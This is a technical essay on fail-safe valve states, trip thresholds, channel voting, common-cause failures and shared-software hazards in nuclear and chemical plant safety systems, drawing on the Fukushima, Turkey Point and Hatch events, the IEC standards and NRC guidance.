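TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) and the National Research Council both attribute the loss of cooling to the automatic isolation. This explanation omits the return valves, which operators had closed on both condensers before the power failed. Neither condenser was running when the tsunami arrived, and without DC power operators could not restart them from the panel. Fail-as-is valves with no closing logic would also have left the core without cooling.

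The closing logic mattered more at 18:18, when some DC power had returned. Operators could then open the outer valves, but not the inner ones, which needed AC power that was still unavailable. If the inner valves had stayed open, the condenser might have started again, although by then the core had gone without cooling for more than two and a half hours. Investigators have therefore argued about how far the inner valves closed.

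The inner valves could close only if the detection circuit lost DC power while their motors still had AC power. The government committee estimated that the valves took 20 to 30 seconds to close and suggested that the AC power failed partway through. An electrical test in April 2011 indicated that all four inner valves were partly open. TEPCO's report assumed that all the isolation valves had closed.

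A commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, disagreed with the committee in 2012. DC power came from batteries or from a charger running on AC power, so the commission argued that the AC couldn't have outlasted the DC and that the closing logic therefore couldn't have worked as designed. It thought condenser A failed to respond after 18:18 because hydrogen from the overheated core had clogged its tubes.

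In its 2014 report, the Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected the first part of this argument. A charger can't power a circuit if water has reached the panel that distributes its current. The panel feeding the detection circuit was in a basement that flooded, while the panel feeding the control logic was upstairs and stayed dry. The detection circuit could therefore have lost power while the logic could still send the command to close. Inspectors found the outer steam valve of condenser B fully closed although no operator had closed it, which supports this explanation.

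Newly released data also let the regulator look at each condenser separately. A recorder that stored one reading a minute showed the outer steam valves still open at 15:36:59. The AC supply to condenser B's inner valves had already failed by then, so these valves probably stayed open, which is hard to reconcile with the April test. Condenser A's inner valves still had power then, but the regulator couldn't tell whether AC or DC failed first afterward, so it left their position undetermined.

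The physical evidence from condenser A is also inconclusive. On 24 March, the water returning from it was at about 135°C to 142°C, compared with 38°C for condenser B. The government committee concluded that something was still flowing, so the inner valves can't have been fully shut, contrary to TEPCO's assumption. The tank had lost water equal to only 15 to 20% of its capacity, so the flow was small. Either partly closed valves or open valves with hydrogen-filled tubes would explain the small flow.

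According to the regulator, the inner valves' final position depended on which electrical panel the seawater reached first. A "fail-closed" label on a drawing may therefore be correct for only one possible order of events.

### The case for closing

The original designers were concerned about a condenser pipe breaking outside the containment. If nobody isolated the break, the reactor would lose steam and water through it. The government committee expected that such a break would also release a large amount of radioactive material and make it hard for operators to enter the building. A closed valve stops the loss while the crew work out what has happened.

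Closing the valves also does little harm if only the detector has failed. Unit 1 had another condenser and a steam-driven pump that could inject water at high pressure. A blown fuse in one detection circuit would have left both available, and operators could have reset the signal and reopened the valves. But the pump needed DC power to start. The tsunami cut that power, which closed the valves as designed but also removed the alternatives that made closing them safe.

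Earthquakes complicate the choice because they can break pipes and cut power at the same time, so a detector's loss of power becomes somewhat better evidence of a break. The government committee found no sign that this had happened at Unit 1. It noted that a large break would have triggered the closing signal and blocked the automatic start at 14:52, but both condensers started normally. The normal start was good evidence that the pipes were intact, but the logic kept no record of it for when the detector lost power 45 minutes later.

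### Checking the fail state in each plant state

The conflict is easier to find if the designer draws up a table for each valve, with plant states across the top and hazards down the side. Each cell gives the safe position. For the isolation condenser's steam valves, it might look like this:

| Hazard | One detection circuit loses power | Outside power fails, other cooling works | All AC and DC power fails |
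|---|---|---|---|
| A condenser pipe breaks | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| The core has too little cooling | Either | Either | Open |

In the first two columns, the valve can fail closed, but in the last column the hazards require opposite valve positions. A table that covered only normal operation would not show this conflict, because the fail state takes effect only when power or signal is lost. No fail state alone can protect against all the hazards in the last column, so the designer has to add another safeguard.

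A second way to operate a safety device can help if it doesn't depend on the same power supply. Unit 1's pressure relief valves had actuators that used DC power to open them at about 7.3 megapascals (MPa). At about 7.7 MPa, the steam could also push the valves open against a spring. The actuators failed with the DC supply, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority judged from a pressure reading that evening that the springs were still working. This protected the reactor from bursting, but it didn't lower the pressure enough for the diesel fire pump to inject water. Lowering it that far would have required the powered actuators.

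Stored energy, such as a charged air bottle or a dedicated battery, can move a valve after the main supply fails. Unit 1's containment vent valves had to stay shut to hold in radioactive gas, but had to open before rising pressure damaged the containment. According to TEPCO, workers opened the motor-driven valve a quarter of the way by hand at about 9:15 on 12 March, but the team sent to an air-operated valve turned back because of radiation. Operators tried that valve three times from the control room, hoping some air was left in it. The containment pressure did not fall until about 14:30, after workers had connected a temporary compressor. An air bottle that someone could release from a safe place might have saved hours, though the designer would still have to choose what the valve does when the bottle runs out.

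The logic can also follow a state-dependent rule. If the detection circuit went dead, the logic could sound an alarm and leave the condenser's valves open unless another instrument, on a separate supply, also indicated a break. Under this rule, the loss of one panel would not have closed the valves. The logic needs power, so the designer must still choose a valve position for a total blackout. According to the table, open is the better choice if nothing else can cool the core.

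A manual device, such as a handwheel or a bypass valve, is useful only where people can reach it. The condenser's inner valves had handwheels, but these were inside the containment. Alternatively, a dead detector could close only the outer valves, which operators could reopen as soon as they had DC power. A break between the containment wall and the outer valve would then keep leaking until someone closed the inner valve. The designer would have to weigh that risk against the risk of losing the condenser.

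### A constructed example from a chemical plant

The same table applies to a chemical reactor that produces heat. This example and its numbers are invented. A stirred vessel holds 5 tonnes of liquid at 80°C, and cooling water in a jacket around it removes the 500 kilowatts of heat the reaction gives off. If the jacket leaked into the vessel, the water would react with the contents and produce flammable gas. A leak detector therefore closes the cooling-water valve through a de-energise-to-trip circuit.

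When the power fails, the feed valve closes, which is right because it stops more material from entering. The cooling-water valve closes as well, although nothing has leaked. The material already in the vessel keeps reacting. If each kilogram needs 2 kilojoules to warm by 1°C, the batch heats up at 3°C a minute at first. If the reaction also doubles its speed with every 10°C, the time in minutes for the temperature to rise by ΔT is

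t = 10 ÷ (3 ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−ΔT/10)).

Suppose the liquid starts to decompose violently at 140°C. The formula gives 4.7 minutes to reach that temperature, compared with 20 minutes at a steady 3°C a minute. The formula ignores the material being used up, which would add a little time. An operator would have at most about five minutes to notice the closed valve, rule out a leak and reopen the valve.

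The designer could settle the equipment as follows:

| Equipment | Safe position in a runaway reaction | Competing hazard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed valve | Closed | None | Fail-closed |
| Cooling-water valve | Open | Water leaks into the vessel | Fail-open, with an energise-to-trip leak detector on a backup supply |
| Vent | Open | Toxic vapour escapes | Fail-closed, with a disc alongside that bursts at a set pressure and leads to a catch tank |

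An open cooling-water valve provides no cooling if the pump that supplies it has stopped, so the designer has to check the whole cooling function. A raised tank could feed the jacket by gravity. If the water warms by 20°C in the jacket, removing 500 kilowatts takes about 6 kilograms of water a second, or about 11 cubic metres over half an hour. But the stirrer would also have stopped, so the jacket would cool the batch less evenly and the tank might not be enough.

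For some chemical reactions, the designer can stop the heat at its source, which isn't possible with a nuclear reactor's residual heat. When the power fails, a valve opens and bottled nitrogen can push a chemical that ends the reaction into the vessel. If the valve opens on a false trigger, the plant loses one batch.

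## Setting thresholds and voting rules for the trigger

A fail state determines what a valve does when the controller has no power or no signal. Most of the time the controller has both, and it closes the valve or leaves it open based on what it measures. The designer must choose which quantity to measure, how high the reading must go, and how many instruments must show that reading before the controller acts.

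### Choosing a signal

It helps to write down the intended condition in words, then list everything else that could produce the same reading. For the autoclosure interlock, the condition is that the plant is returning to operating pressure with the RHR suction valves open. A technician refilling an instrument line, a test signal or a blown fuse can produce the same reading. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give two examples from fire detection. Reflected sunlight can set off a flame detector when nothing is burning. A welding torch can also set it off, in which case the detector has worked correctly but there is no fire to put out.

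A more direct measurement removes some of these look-alikes. The interlock measures the pressure of the reactor's water, but the danger is to the weaker piping beyond the valves. A transmitter on that piping would measure the pressure that could burst it, though someone could still pressurise its instrument line by mistake.

Adding a measurement of a different physical quantity usually helps more, because few mistakes affect both measurements. The water at Sequoyah was 144°F when the pressure signal closed the valve. A plant returning to operating pressure is normally much hotter, so logic that also required a temperature above, say, 300°F would have left the valve open. It would also leave the valve open during a real pressure surge in cold water, but the relief valves handle those surges.

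A time delay filters out brief disturbances. At Davis-Besse, the false low-water signal cleared within three seconds, but both main steam valves still closed. A five-second delay would have kept them open. If the water really had been low, the controller would have acted five seconds late, so the designer has to check how much harm could occur in that time. A delay does not protect against a lasting fault such as a drifting transmitter.

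A plausibility check compares a reading with what the plant can physically do. The gauge at Nine Mile Point 2 stuck at 410 inches while operators were draining water. Simple software could have raised an alarm because the reading wasn't falling. Sudden changes are harder to judge because pressure in a pipe full of water can jump within seconds, so a rule that rejected every sudden rise might reject a real one.

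The controller also needs a separate code for "no valid data". Many industrial transmitters send 4 milliamps at the bottom of their range and 20 at the top, so the controller can recognise the zero current from a cut wire as a fault. In the Westinghouse relay design, high pressure and a dead circuit gave the same signal, so both had to trigger the same response. With separate codes, the designer could choose closure for high pressure and an alarm for the dead circuit.

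### Moving the threshold

Even a well-chosen signal varies a little, so the designer must decide how high a reading must be before the controller acts. In an invented example, a chemical plant's cooling water flows past a toxic liquid in a heat exchanger and then out to a river. An analyser tests the water once a day, and if the reading exceeds a threshold, the controller closes the cooling-water line. The chance that a leak has started since the last test is one in 10,000, or about one leak in 27 years. Readings in clean water are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a leak, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is still 1.

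Bayes' rule gives the chance that a closure is justified:

P(leak given closure) = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

Here p is the chance of a leak, m is the chance that the test misses one, and f is the chance that clean water gives a reading above the threshold. With the threshold at 3, m is 2.3% and f is 0.135%, so the result is

0.0001 × 0.977 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.977 + 0.9999 × 0.00135) ≈ 0.07.

The analyser finds nearly 98% of leaks and is wrong on only one clean day in 740, but about 14 of every 15 closures are still false. There are so many clean days that a small error rate on them produces far more triggers than the leaks do. Other thresholds give these results:

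| Threshold | Leaks missed by a test | One false closure every | Share of closures that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 44 days | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 5 months | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2 years | 7% |
| 3.5 | 6.7% | 12 years | 29% |
| 4 | 16% | 86 years | 73% |

The RHR suction valves had a similar record. Of the 27 closures recorded through 1981, 25 (93%) happened without a real pressure rise. The close match with the example is a coincidence, but in both cases the condition is rare and the controller has many opportunities to be wrong.

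The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. At that threshold, a reading exactly on the line makes the expected harm of closing equal to the expected harm of not closing. If F is the harm from a false closure and M the harm from a missed leak, the best threshold in this example is

2.5 + ln[(1 − p)F ÷ (pM)] ÷ 5.

The formula gives a threshold of 2.5 if a missed leak is 10,000 times as harmful as a false closure, and 3.4 if it is 100 times as harmful. If the two are equally harmful, as they might be when the closure stops essential cooling, the threshold rises to 4.3, and each test misses about a quarter of leaks. A designer who thinks of a false closure as a day's lost output will therefore set the threshold much too low for a line that carries essential cooling.

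A second measurement improves the trade-off between false closures and missed leaks. Suppose the plant adds an instrument that detects leaks by a different physical effect, with the same spread of readings, and the controller closes the line only if both readings exceed 2.5. If the instruments' errors are independent, false closures fall to about one every 71 years, and the pair misses 1.2% of leaks. A single instrument with its threshold at 4 has a similar rate of false closures but misses 16%. Requiring readings above 2.5 from the first instrument on two successive days delays closure by a day, and gives the same figures as the pair only if the instrument's errors don't last from one day to the next.

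### Voting between channels

A channel is an instrument with its wiring and logic. Voting rules set how many channels must agree before the controller acts. In a 1oo2 design, either of two channels can close the valve. A 2oo2 design needs both, and 2oo3 needs any two of three.

Suppose each channel develops faults at a rate λ that would stop it from responding to a real condition, and staff find these faults only in a test every τ hours. At time t after a test, a single channel has failed with probability of about λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval. A 1oo2 design misses a demand only if both channels have failed, which has a probability of (λt)² and averages (λτ)²/3. In a 2oo2 design, one failed channel is enough to block the action, so the average is λτ. In a 2oo3 design, the failure of any of the three pairs of channels blocks the action, so the probability is 3(λt)² and the average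 is (λτ)².

Each channel gives false votes at a rate of s per hour, and a repair takes r hours. In a 1oo2 design, a false vote from either channel closes the valve, so false trips occur at a rate of 2s. In a 2oo2 design, the first false vote also comes at a rate of 2s, but the valve closes only if the other channel also gives a false vote during the repair. The chance of that is sr, so the false trip rate is 2s²r. In a 2oo3 design, the first false vote comes at a rate of 3s and either of the other two channels can give the second, so the false trip rate is 6s²r.

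The table uses λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, τ = 8,760 hours (one year), s = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and r = 24 hours:

| Design | Average chance of missing a demand | Result | Rate of false trips | One false trip every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | s | 23 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2s | 11 years |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 2s²r | 95,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6s²r | 32,000 years |

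All eight formulas agree with the general equations in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), a conference paper by a safety consultant. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives equivalent missed-demand results for 1oo2 and 2oo3, expressed as 4/3 and 4 times the square of the single-channel value.

Adding a second channel can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 makes missed demands much rarer but doubles the false trips. Going from 1oo1 to 2oo2, a change that the NRC assessed for the RHR suction valves, makes false trips much rarer but doubles the missed demands. A third channel allows a design that makes both errors rarer than in 1oo1.

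The formulas assume that the channels are identical and fail independently at constant rates, and that both λτ and sr are far below 1. They also assume that staff test all the channels at the same time and find every hidden fault, that repairs after a test take negligible time, and that a false vote is obvious at once. Real demands must also be rare. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, prefer the average missed-demand measure for functions that face less than one demand a year and work independently of the ordinary control system.

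### When channels fail together

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Channels may share a power supply, a sensing line, a maintenance crew or software with the same fault. A common way to allow for this is to treat a fraction β of each channel's failures as common-cause failures, which affect all the channels at once. In a 1oo2 or 2oo3 design, this adds βλτ/2 to the chance of missing a demand. In a 2oo2 or 2oo3 design, it adds βs to the rate of false trips. The independent failures shrink to a fraction 1 − β of their former rate. With β at 5%, the results become:

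| Design | Average chance of missing a demand | Part due to common cause | One false trip every | Part due to common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 11 years | Little |
| 2oo2 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 3% | 455 years | 99.6% |
| 2oo3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 76% | 451 years | 98.7% |

The 2oo3 design now has a false trip every 451 years instead of every 32,000 years. Cutting the repair time from 24 hours to one would lengthen the interval by only about five years. Separate power supplies and sensing lines would lengthen it far more.

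The small improvement in missed demands for 2oo2, from 8.8 to 8.5 × 10⁻³, is expected. *Frequently Asked Question*, from the functional-safety consultancy exida, explains that a larger common-cause share slightly lowers this figure but makes false trips worse. A single failed channel already disables a 2oo2 design, so two failures do less harm if they coincide than if they occur at different times.

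Field data suggest that 5% is too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They discussed the failures with operating staff and sorted them into independent and common-cause. They then suggested a β for each type of equipment:

| Equipment | Suggested β | Earlier handbook value |
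|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 11% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 20% | 5% |
| Gas and fire detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 15% | 6% |

With β at 15%, the chance of missing a demand rises to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ for 1oo2 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ for 2oo3, so 1oo2 loses almost all of its advantage. These chances are about 2.8 and 2.5 times those at 5%, respectively. However, the shares varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups. A plant should adjust the averages to its own conditions, and Hauge and colleagues provide checklists for doing so.

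The study counted only hidden faults that would stop equipment from acting, so its shares don't apply directly to false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that failures to act and false trips may have different shared causes. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a shutdown valve from closing but can't make it close too early. The 5% share for false trips in these calculations is therefore an assumption.

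Methods also differ in how they count common-cause failures. Lundteigen and Rausand compare their formulas with those of the PDS method, which the Norwegian oil and gas industry uses. For 2oo3 voting, the PDS method multiplies the common-cause term by 2.0, which would double the rate in the example to one false trip in about 230 years.

### What the voting formulas leave out

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events that engineers often treat as one. A spurious operation is one element acting without a demand, such as a single transmitter reading high. A spurious trip is the whole safety function acting without a demand, and a spurious shutdown is the process partly or fully stopping as a result. In a 2oo3 design, a single spurious operation should not cause a spurious trip or shutdown. The term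 "spurious shutdown" fits the RHR valves poorly because the reactor had already shut down.

Their analysis adds two sources of false trips to the channel faults counted by s. One is detected faults, because some designs trip when a self-test finds that a channel could no longer respond to a real demand. In those designs the rate of detected faults adds to s, while in others the same faults only raise an alarm. The designer of a 2oo3 system has to decide how a faulty channel votes. If it counts as a vote to close the valve, only one of the other two channels has to agree, but if it counts as a vote against, both must.

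The other source of false trips is a false demand, such as the welding torch. All the channels may respond to it correctly, in which case voting would not prevent the trip. Suppose a false demand occurs once in ten years and every channel responds. The 2oo3 design would then have about 0.1 false trips a year from false demands and 0.002 from its own faults. Adding channels would barely reduce the total, but choosing a better signal could remove most of the false trips.

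The false-trip rate for a complete safety function is the sum of the rates for its sensors, logic and valves. Ye gives the example of two shutdown valves in series on one pipe. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so either can also stop it by mistake. The RHR suction line has this layout. If each valve's actuator closed wrongly at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, the two together would cut off the cooling about once every 11 years, even if the sensors never gave a false signal.

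Trip records are therefore a useful check on a calculation, but a record with few trips can't establish the rate precisely. Lundteigen and Rausand treat false trips as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. Under that model, if a plant has no false trips in ten years, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.3 a year, which doesn't confirm a prediction of one in 451 years. A single false trip in those ten years would be strong evidence against the prediction, though, because the chance of one would be only about 2% if the prediction were correct.

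The constant rate is also an assumption. At Davis-Besse, partial SFRCS trips on false low-level readings rose from zero to a rate of nearly five a year after Toledo Edison replaced some transmitters. An average over the plant's whole life would have hidden the change.

### When a "safe failure" is dangerous

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which applies to the process industry. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment, as current.

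IEC 61511 requires the designer to specify a maximum allowable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. According to Ye, IEC 61511 gives no formula for calculating the rate, and engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on missed demands. Lundteigen and Rausand write that the standard requires designers to consider the rate when they choose a design but gives no method for doing so.

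IEC 61508 defines a safe failure as one that makes a safety function operate spuriously and so puts the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there, or one that makes such an operation more likely. The definition assumes that the state after a trip is safe. This is usually true for a pump that fills a tank, but the same kind of failure starts an accident in a valve that feeds the cooling of a shut-down reactor.

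Lundteigen and Rausand acknowledge that a false trip can create a hazard, such as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving, or when a valve closes on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that separates the oil, gas and water from a well. They and Ye also describe less direct dangers. Every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake, and operators who stop trusting a protection system may bypass it.

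The classification affects which design looks best. Suppose a real demand comes once in 100 years and missing it always does harm. Suppose also that a false trip stops a cooling function, and that in 1% of cases nobody restores it before harm occurs. NRC assumed the same 1% for operators failing to restore auxiliary feedwater. With a 5% common-cause share, the expected numbers of harmful events per million years of operation are:

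| Design | From missed demands | From false trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 44 | 438 | 482 |
| 1oo2 | 2 | 876 | 878 |
| 2oo2 | 85 | 22 | 107 |
| 2oo3 | 3 | 22 | 25 |

1oo2 is the best of the four designs if false trips count as safe, because only the first column then matters, but it is the worst if they count as harmful, with 35 times as many harmful events as 2oo3. On these figures, 1oo2 is better than 2oo3 only if fewer than about one false trip in 185,000 does harm.

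The same definition is part of the safe failure fraction, which IEC 61508 uses to decide how much redundancy a design needs. The fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected by self-tests. In the example, each channel has five safe failures for every undetected dangerous one, so the fraction is 83%. If the manufacturer changed the channel so that it gave nine false votes for every undetected dangerous failure, the fraction would rise to 90%. The channel would score better because it tripped falsely more often. In *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, a presentation of her doctoral research, Lundteigen (2009) argues that designers shouldn't use the fraction as a design parameter.

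Defenders of the standards can reply that this criticism misreads the definition. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, quotes IEC 61508's definition of a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved". A reactor core without cooling is not in such a state, so a failure that closes the valve isn't safe, and an analyst who labels it safe has misapplied the standard. They can also say that the label applies to one safety function at a time. A false closure doesn't stop the isolation function from isolating, so it isn't one of that function's missed demands. It belongs in the analysis of the cooling function, where it is a dangerous failure. And in much of the process industry, stopping the plant is the safe response.

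The reply is a sound reading of the text, and its rule of counting the failure once under each function it affects is workable. But the rule works only if someone analyses the cooling function and includes the isolation valve in it. Industry practice doesn't encourage that. The PDS method, as Lundteigen (2007) describes it, counts spurious trips as lost production. OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes them as critical failures, but again because they interrupt production.

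A good way to correct this is to base the maximum trip rate that IEC 61511 requires on harm. If the plant can accept ten harmful events per million years from false trips, and 1% of false trips do harm, the limit is one false trip in 1,000 years. The 2oo3 design in the example exceeds that limit, with one in 451 years before counting look-alikes or the valves themselves. The designer could meet the limit by cutting the common-cause share of false votes from 5% to about 2%, or could instead make recovery reliable enough that fewer than about one false trip in 220 does harm.

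## Checking shared software for wrong and simultaneous actions

Separate power supplies and sensing lines reduce the share of hardware failures that affect several channels at once, but they do not protect against an error in a program that every channel runs. Parts wear out at different times, so when one transmitter breaks, the other two usually still work. Copies of a program all contain the same error, and they receive nearly the same readings because their channels monitor the same plant. A condition that triggers the error in one copy will therefore probably trigger it in all of them.

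Suppose a program gives the wrong answer to one real demand in 1,000. If three channels failed independently, a 2oo3 vote would fail about three times in a million demands. If all three run the same program on the same readings, the vote fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as a single channel would. Voting also doesn't stop a false trigger caused by the program, because all three channels make the same mistake.

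Shared software can also act wrongly in several systems at once. A digital platform may run the logic for dozens of valves and pumps and take its readings from one network. For example, a digital version of the Davis-Besse logic might set every steam pressure to zero when it restarts. Until fresh readings arrived, it would register low pressure in both steam generators and shut off auxiliary feedwater to both, even though no pipe had broken and no operator had pressed a button.

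*Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) sorts common-cause failures by what the equipment shares. Two systems may depend on the same controller or outside resource, or they may have separate controllers with a common design or location. Moving one of two identical computers to another building removes the shared location but leaves the shared design. The protection system of the APR1400, a Korean pressurized water reactor, also has a shared design, since 16 identical processors make up its voting logic.

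### The redundancy-guided method

Analysts who use STPA usually leave redundant copies out of the control diagram until the last stage, so they can overlook that four of them run the same program. In *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020) present RESHA, a method that includes the copies from the start. It came out of a project at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They demonstrate it on a digital system that shuts down a reactor by dropping its control rods.

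The analysts first sketch the system, which in their example has four ways to trip the reactor: the main protection system, a separate automatic backup, and manual commands from either the control room or a remote shutdown room. The main protection system has four divisions, matching sets of equipment that monitor the plant in parallel. In each division, bistable processors compare readings with set limits and send trip signals to logic processors, which vote. Output modules pass the result to selective processors, which open the trip breakers.

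The second step is a fault tree of hardware failures alone, with "the reactor fails to trip when it should" at the top. In the third, the analysts draw the control diagram in layers, from the whole system down to single modules, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Counting every signal from a bistable processor to each logic processor separately would give 512 candidate unsafe control actions for the bistable processors alone. The analysts assumed that each signal leaves the processor once and that the wiring then splits it, which left 128. This assumption removed the other 384 from the analysis, although nobody had shown that they were harmless. It also removed any fault that sends the right signal to some logic processors and the wrong one to others. The full analysis had 196 unsafe control actions.

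Next, the analysts added the relevant unsafe commands to the fault tree as software failures and looked for duplicates. They assumed that parts with the same function are identical, and gave each group of identical parts a common software failure, either within one division or across all four. To keep the tree manageable, they left out failures shared by only two or three divisions. According to one passage in the paper, the tree includes unwanted trip commands, but the results list only missing and late ones, the two kinds that can prevent a timely trip.

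In the sixth step, software solves the tree for its minimal cut sets. A common failure of many copies counts as one event:

| Part of the system | Fewest events that prevent a trip | Combinations of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system alone | 1 | 13 |
| Both automatic systems | 2 | 52 |
| Both automatic systems and the manual commands | 4 | 468 |

All 13 single events in the first row are common-cause failures, so the four redundant divisions give no protection against any of them, and the plant would depend on the backup and the operators. Five of the failures are in hardware and eight are in software. The software failures come from four types of processor or module, each of which can either fail to send the trip command or send it too late.

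The last step is to look for causes. The bistable processors might all send a late command because their shared program is slow, in which case a differently written program could help. They might also be late because the steam pressure reading is wrong. A different program would receive the same wrong reading, so the remedy is another kind of measurement.

The method has no probabilities at this stage, so it ranks combinations by size alone. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that a larger combination can be more likely than a smaller one.

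### Applying the method to unwanted actions

The published example is about a missed trigger. Its list of hazards includes an unwanted shutdown, but only as a loss of power generation and public confidence. An assessor concerned about cooling has to repeat the analysis with a different top event, such as "every cooling train isolated while the core needs cooling".

A trip is missed only if all four routes fail, so the routes meet at an AND gate, but any one of them can cause an unwanted trip, so for that fault they meet at an OR gate. A single mistaken command from the control room would be enough to cause an unwanted trip, so the system that had no single point of failure in the table would have several. Adding a diverse backup that can also close a cooling valve therefore makes a missed trip less likely and an unwanted one more likely, much as going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 does.

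The relevant commands also change. For the trip system, the analysts ignored commands that last too long, since it hardly matters how long a trip signal continues once the rods have dropped. For a suction valve, however, a "close" command that stays on after the pressure has returned to normal may damage the core.

### Turkey Point's self-test

A load sequencer starts a plant's emergency pumps one after another, so that they don't all draw their starting current at once. The two PWRs at Turkey Point in Florida each had two trains, and each train had its own sequencer. All four sequencers ran the same software. NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995) contains the report that the owner, Florida Power & Light (FPL), filed after one of them failed. On 3 November 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was shut down. During a test at Unit 4, a Unit 3 sequencer received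 a valid emergency signal but didn't start its pump.

Each sequencer tested itself continuously, running 15 simulated emergencies in a cycle of about 16 hours. If a real signal arrived, the test was supposed to stop and let the sequencer start the pumps. In five of the simulations, the test stopped, but a second signal kept blocking the start commands. The test had set up this block, and the real emergency signal kept it in place. With its self-test on, each sequencer was therefore out of action for about five hours in every 16.

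The blocked equipment included a residual heat removal (RHR) pump. Four of the five simulations blocked signals from the sequencer's own unit. An emergency signal had a one-in-four chance of starting neither RHR pump if the self-tests of a unit's two sequencers ran in step, and a one-in-16 chance if their cycles were unrelated. The defect did no harm when outside power had also failed, and crews could start the pumps by hand, so FPL estimated that it raised the risk of core damage by only about 3%.

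This was a missed trigger, and it had happened before. A pump had failed to start during an earlier unneeded actuation, but staff couldn't reproduce the failure and attributed it to an intermittent fault. Once they understood the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will on a simulator. NRC inspectors also found that FPL had responded too narrowly to an earlier notice about a sequencer self-test at another plant. They treated the company's inadequate design, review and testing of its own sequencers as an apparent violation.

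FPL switched the self-tests off. According to the NRC, the utility then reran the verification test on a training sequencer to confirm that the software handled every safety signal in that mode. Staff inspected the panels every eight hours instead. These inspections would find some faults later than a working self-test would, but they couldn't block a pump.

### Hatch and the missing data

Unit 2 at Hatch, a boiling-water plant in Georgia, shut down automatically from full power on 7 March 2008. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) confirms that the plant lost its feedwater and that the reactor tripped on low water. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero before two emergency systems restored it. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it. The notification doesn't mention software, and when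 it was filed the plant was investigating why the feedwater had stopped.

In the *Washington Post*, Krebs (2008) linked the shutdown to a software update on a single computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on both. Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* quotes the article's explanation that restarting the computer reset the control system's data, and that safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water. Krebs attributes this explanation to a report filed with the NRC.

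The water level did fall, so a false reading can't be the whole explanation. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data stopped the feedwater and the reactor then tripped, correctly, on a real low level. If so, the Hatch event was a false trigger, in which missing data looked like a plant condition and the response removed a source of cooling. The evidence for the software's role is weaker than at Turkey Point because it comes from a newspaper account.

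If the account is right, a "no valid data" code might not have helped, because a program that overwrites a stored value with zero may leave a number that looks valid. The computer also had no safety role, so a search limited to safety controllers would have missed it.

### What NRC asks for

NRC staff review digital safety systems against Branch Technical Position 7-19, which applies a policy that the agency's commissioners set in 1993. An applicant must look for common-cause failures and show that the plant can cope if the safety software fails during any accident in the plant's safety analysis. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a different way to perform that function that is unlikely to fail in the same way. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that don't depend on the safety computers.

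In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy so that an applicant can use risk estimates to argue for less diversity where a common failure would add little risk. Revision 9 of BTP 7-19, from May 2024, added this change to the staff's guidance. An executive order of May 2025 required NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months, by November 2026. An applicant should therefore check which text is in force before designing to Revision 9.

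BTP 7-19 covers spurious operation as well as lost functions. An applicant has to consider what happens if a hidden defect makes equipment operate without a demand, and whether the plant's safety analysis already covers the result. Earlier guidance treated spurious operation as the lesser concern, partly because operators would notice it at once. That is reasonable for a reactor trip, but if a cooling valve closes, the crew must still restore cooling after noticing the closure, and they may notice it late if the same software also drives their displays.

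### Checks for an assessor

The first check is to feed the software bad data and watch every output, including those of systems that don't use the data directly. The tester cuts, freezes, delays and zeroes each input signal, and also replaces it with a believable wrong value. The tester then repeats this on all the inputs that share a network or power supply at once, since the worst commands may come only when several readings go wrong together. The tester should also use a test rig to restart and update every computer that can write to the control system, even those on the business network.

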